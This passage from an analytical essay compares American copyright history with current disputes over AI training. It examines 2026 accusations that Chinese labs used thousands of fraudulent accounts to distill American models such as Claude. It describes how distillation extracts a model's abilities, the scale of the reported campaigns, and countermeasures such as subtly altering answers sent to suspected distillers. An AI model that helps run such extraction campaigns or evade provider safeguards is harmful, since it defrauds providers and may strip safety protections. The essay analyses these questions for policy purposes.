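The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright owners, takes the opposite view. *Setting the Record Straight About America's Copyright and AI Policy*, which it published in 2025, says that America's advantage "is and always has been our intellectual property system". It attributes the country's lead in innovation to strong laws and answers the China argument with the line "We want to beat China, not be China."

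"Always" is wrong for foreign authors before 1891 and for most foreign inventors before 1861, though it is easier to defend for American inventors. Elsewhere the Alliance refers to a long history of protecting "American intellectual property". Read literally, that is accurate, because the law protected Americans' work long before it gave foreigners the same rights.

As evidence, the Alliance cites the size of the copyright industries today. The core copyright industries added more than $2 trillion to the American economy, almost 8 percent of the total, and foreign sales of major copyright products came to over $272 billion. These figures show that a lot of valuable activity takes place under copyright, but they don't measure how much of it would disappear under a broader fair use rule. They also include software, and some software companies want that broader rule.

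In *AI's Piracy Problem*, the Alliance's president, Kupferschmid (2026), used a subtitle to make the moral version of the argument, "You Can't Build an Empire on Stolen Goods". American publishing complicates this claim, because Harper became one of the country's largest publishers while reprinting British books, often paying little for them. Kupferschmid could reply that those books were not stolen, because American law did not protect them, whereas the series is about copies from illegal sources. That reply is sound, but it shifts the argument from what makes an industry succeed to what is legal.

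In its October brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026) relies much less on history. It argues that past fair use cases do not decide new ones and tries to distinguish the precedents OpenAI cites, including the Google Books case. It also says developers who knowingly used pirated copies should find it harder to claim fair use. This is a better argument for a court because it does not depend on an account of American growth that is only half true.

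### Where the comparison with British reprints holds

The reprint trade is the closest American precedent for AI training, because both involve copying books on a large scale without permission. The main difference is that AI developers copy American authors as well as foreign ones. The British authors who lost money from reprinting could not vote in American elections, but they still had copyright in Britain, their main market. American novelists have no separate home market to fall back on. If unlicensed training reduces what authors earn, it could therefore discourage writing more than reprinting did.

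The law was also much clearer then. The 1790 act expressly allowed the reprints, so publishers could invest knowing they were legal. Developers have built their models while the courts were still deciding whether training was legal. If Stein and the higher courts rule that training is fair use, the developers will have acted lawfully, like the reprinters. If not, the better comparison is with Americans who infringed one another's patents.

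Readers gained from the reprinting of novels because anyone with a press could do it, and competition pushed prices down. Free training data first lowers the costs of a few large firms, and users benefit if those firms compete. The Justice Department argues that licence fees would reduce competition by keeping small developers out, but the cost of computing already excludes many of them. Because data is only one of a developer's expenses, users may gain less from free training data than readers did from reprinted novels.

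The German science books that Americans reprinted during the Second World War are a better comparison in this respect, because researchers used them to produce new work. But publishers paid royalties for those reprints, so the rise in citations is better evidence for the benefits of cheap access than for those of free access.

It is harder to compare how far each kind of copying replaces the original. Someone who bought Harper's edition of a Dickens novel did not need the London one. A model trained on a novel seldom replaces it, because a reader who wants the book still has to get a copy. News may be different, because a chatbot that looks up an article and summarises it can save the reader a visit to the publisher's site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers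 probably was not.

Nineteenth-century American authors also complained of a kind of market dilution, saying that cheap British novels were crowding out their own, although nobody had copied their books. Khan found little sign of this in the prices and careers she studied. Her finding is some reason to be cautious about predictions that AI will ruin authors, but publishers had a limited number of British novelists to reprint, while AI can produce new books in almost unlimited numbers.

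Congress had no treaty obligations to foreign authors before 1891. The Berne Convention and TRIPS now require it to give them national treatment, so it could not bring back the 1790 rule and let developers train without payment on foreign books alone. Fair use avoids that problem because it applies to American and foreign authors alike. But TRIPS also limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. Another government could argue that free commercial training on whole works fails this test. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against an American exemption for bars and shops that played broadcast music. The United States paid compensation for a time but kept the exemption, so a treaty challenge over training might cost it money without changing the law.

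### Whether AI licences resemble advance sheets

American publishers who bought advance sheets paid for a head start on books they were free to copy anyway. The Department of Justice describes a similar arrangement in a footnote. It says publishers can sell AI developers special access to "real-time, pay-walled, proprietary" material whether or not training is fair use, and that some already do.

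OpenAI signed licensing agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, and Amazon signed one with the Times in 2025. The Copyright Alliance cites such deals as evidence that unlicensed training harms a working market, which matters for the fourth fair use factor, market harm. The argument is partly circular, since a lost fee counts as harm only if the developer owed one. The reprint trade shows that people sometimes pay for what they could legally take, and such payments need not create a legal right.

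The prices in today's deals are hard to interpret because a developer may be paying for fresh news, for convenient access to an archive, or to avoid a lawsuit. Only the first two reasons would remain if courts ruled that training is fair use. If the threat of lawsuits accounts for most of the price, OpenAI's current payments are a poor guide to what publishers would earn after such a ruling.

The largest of the old payments went to authors such as Dickens, who were famous and had new work to sell. AI licensing may follow the same pattern, as Shimel suspects. News Corp and the Financial Times can negotiate with OpenAI, but a small publisher usually cannot find out whether a model was trained on its articles. Novelists could do even worse, because they don't have new material to sell every day as newspapers do, and a developer that can lawfully train on one purchased copy of a novel has little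 reason to pay the author for access.

British authors' payments also depended on trade courtesy. AI developers have no such custom, and agreeing to divide up authors among themselves would risk an antitrust case. Without a legal right to payment or a similar custom, most authors would probably be paid as little as British writers were before trade courtesy.

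## Chinese firms training on the outputs of American models

American AI companies defend their right to train on other people's books and articles but object when Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models. In 2026 the US government took up their complaint. Chinese developers are now taking technology from the leading country, much as early American industry took it from Britain.

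### How distillation works

Suppose a developer has a small model that is bad at algebra. The developer sends 100,000 problems to a stronger model, saves its worked solutions, and trains the small model to predict them word by word. The small model gets better at algebra, including on problems that were not among the 100,000, even though the developer never sees the stronger model's parameters.

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is often uncontroversial. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. She adds that academics often distill commercial models, which most people accept if the result does not compete with the original.

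OpenAI, Google and Anthropic concluded that the Chinese distillation they detected broke their terms of service because its purpose was to train competing models. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, but a copyright claim would be harder to make. American copyright requires a human author, so a company probably has no copyright in most of what its model writes. Copyright also doesn't protect the facts or methods in an answer.

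Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese reply to the accusations, points out that no clear precedent settles whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. Toner thinks trade-secret law might apply if a company used distillation to recreate a competitor's training data. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws are probably too weak to deal with industrial-scale extraction.

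### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its model, Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools |
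| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

In a White House memo on 23 April, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He promised to share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios accepted that the copies did not match the full abilities of the originals. According to ASIS International, he worried that they could appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

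The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The act would have the Commerce Department identify and publicly name foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks". Officials would then decide whether to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze offenders' American property. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the act would cost $35 million through 2031.

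The act's sponsor, Huizenga, also offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its version of that bill in July, while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). The model theft act had still not become law by 15 November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A newer, milder House bill would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

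In July the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. It called the American charges baseless and a double standard, according to the Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026).

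On 8 September three US security agencies made the most detailed accusation so far in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They said that the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reports that she credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. Neither report quotes her answering the specific claims about any company.

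### How much distillation contributes

The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' AI development. Toner had told the Senate in April that several other factors were "at least as important". Some of these are legitimate, such as the skill of Chinese engineers, and others are illegitimate, such as hacking and theft by insiders. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, though she said public information did not show how large its role was.

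The advisory contains no measurement of how much distillation improved any model, though the agencies may have secret evidence. They infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show only how hard the companies tried.

Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But several of the twelve did not exist when R1 first came out in January 2025. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain why some of these are listed, but not GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025.

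*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the best public case that distillation matters. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic detected contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By another estimate, DeepSeek trained R1 on only about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. CNAS says that even a third of the extracted text would exceed this "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be roughly 8 to 21 times as large.

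DeepSeek accounted for under 1 percent of the exchanges and MiniMax for about four-fifths. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they contained perhaps 1 to 4 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set. The comparison is more informative for MiniMax because of its larger share. These figures exclude any exchanges Anthropic missed and anything the companies took from other American models.

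A proper test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that outside researchers have neither the model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models do relatively well on coding tests and worse on abstract puzzles, which may be because coding ability is easier to distill or because their developers concentrate on skills that customers will pay for.

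CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a very competitive market would not use distillation if it didn't work. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, since even a modest improvement could be worth the price of the accounts.

The Fudan paper stresses that distillation can't account for the methods DeepSeek developed to cut the memory and computing that a model needs, because nobody could copy such a design from a chatbot's answers. The paper defends Chinese industry, but Toner also says that distillation cannot "steal" a whole model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training.

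Kimi K3 seems to fit this description. British and American government testers found that it performed well below other frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. If Moonshot did distill Fable, it did not obtain all of Fable's abilities. The public evidence fits Toner's view better than the agencies'.

### The parallel with early American manufacturers

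People compared China with the young United States before distillation became an issue. The Associated Press did so in *US to China*, and Peng, Ahlstrom and colleagues compared the two countries' policies in 2017. Chow's *The AI industrial revolution* (2026) compares the AI contest with the original Industrial Revolution, but mainly to ask why China now innovates when Western critics had said it could only copy.

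American officials disagree about where copying will lead. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the newer House bill, fears that China will stay six to twelve months behind at 5 to 10 percent of the cost and then "leapfrog" the United States. Bessent says that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us". American history partly supports Harrigan, since Americans copied British spinning machines and still took the industrial lead later. But they took it largely with technology of their own, so Bessent may be right about a company that only distills.

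Samuel Slater knew how to build a water frame and repair it when it failed, whereas a firm that distills a model gets its answers without learning how the model works. Slater's closest modern equivalent is probably a researcher who changes jobs. Toner notes that some of the most valuable secrets in AI are only a sentence or two long and often travel "inside the heads of researchers".

Distillation is more like the later stage of textile copying, when the Waltham company's own mechanics could work from a drawing. Likewise, a company can make good use of a competitor's outputs only if it already has the chips and skill to train a large model.

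The copiers also broke different kinds of rules. Slater emigrated in defiance of a British statute that he had never personally agreed to. A company that opens an account accepts the provider's terms, and if it uses a false identity, as Anthropic alleges, it also deceives the provider. That makes distillation look worse than what Slater did. On the other hand, Parliament made the law that Slater broke, whereas an AI company writes its own terms and can forbid things that the law allows.

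The model theft act would give those private terms some of the force of the British bans. Under one part of its definition, a foreign company commits an extraction attack if it breaks terms that forbid using a model's outputs to train another model. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in general but thinks this definition is too broad. The act would protect only American-owned models, so an American company that distilled a Chinese model would face no penalty under it. In 1793, Congress similarly allowed only citizens to apply for patents.

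Britain tried to keep its machines at home, but American AI companies want to sell access to their models almost everywhere, though Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. This limits how strictly they can screen users, because checks that catch distillers will also block some ordinary customers, as Toner warns. The agencies suggest "subtly" altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. BASF did something similar when it left the catalysts out of its ammonia patents.

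Copying can now do more harm to those copied. Hardly any inventor lost money to Slater's mill, but distillers copy models whose developers are still recovering their costs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If cheap copies take enough customers, American companies will have less money for research, though nobody has measured how many sales they have lost this way.

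Cheap models bring gains too, as cheap cotton cloth did. Axios reports that American businesses are increasingly choosing Chinese models because they cost less.

### Security

Spinning machines had little direct military use, whereas American officials treat AI as a matter of national security. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also warns that foreign governments could use the distilled models for surveillance and war. CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek.

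These dangers are a good reason to care about what Chinese models can do, but a weaker reason to single out distillation, because a model that a company developed entirely on its own could be just as dangerous. Distillation matters here to the extent that it gives a company dangerous abilities sooner. That depends on how much distillation contributes to a model's abilities, which nobody has measured.

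Anthropic also has a stake in how people explain Chinese progress. It has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argues that fast progress by Chinese laboratories does not show that these restrictions are failing, because much of it came from American models. That could be true, but it also depends on how much distillation contributes.

### The charge of inconsistency

After Anthropic's February announcement, Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" *It's hard to feel sorry for AI companies* (Collins, 2026) says in its headline that China is giving the companies "a taste of their own medicine". Lichtenberg (2026) more neutrally described the dispute as part of a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

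The companies reply that training on published works is different from extracting a competitor's model. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to competitors using it to obtain in a fraction of the time what took others years to build. A distilled model, unlike one trained on novels, is usually meant to do the same work as the original for the same customers. The appeals court made a similar distinction when it ruled against Ross Intelligence. The alleged use of false identities also distinguishes these cases from buying a book and training on it.

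This distinction is reasonable, but it does not fully clear the American companies. Anthropic settled a claim that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries, which is hard to describe as reading what authors had chosen to publish. News publishers say that chatbots do compete with them. Many websites also forbid automated copying in their terms, and a company that wants others to respect its terms should explain why it may ignore those of the websites it copies.

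China's counter-charge is weaker on the evidence made public so far. The Fudan paper's main example is Cursor, an American coding company that built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first failed to mention it. Cursor can fairly be criticised for not giving credit, but this was not distillation, and Cursor did not have to get around any access restriction because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for others to download and build on. A better example in the paper is Alpaca and Vicuna, which American universities built with outputs from OpenAI's models. No one in Washington called this theft, but both were research projects, not commercial competitors.

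American conduct in the 1790s has even less bearing on what Moonshot may do today. The comparison weakens the claim that a country catching up should never copy the leader, but it doesn't release a company from terms it accepted, and Anthropic and OpenAI had no part in Slater's copying. Chang's argument about fairness to countries that are catching up also applies poorly here, because he was defending poor countries with little technology of their own, and the Chinese laboratories are among the most advanced in the world.
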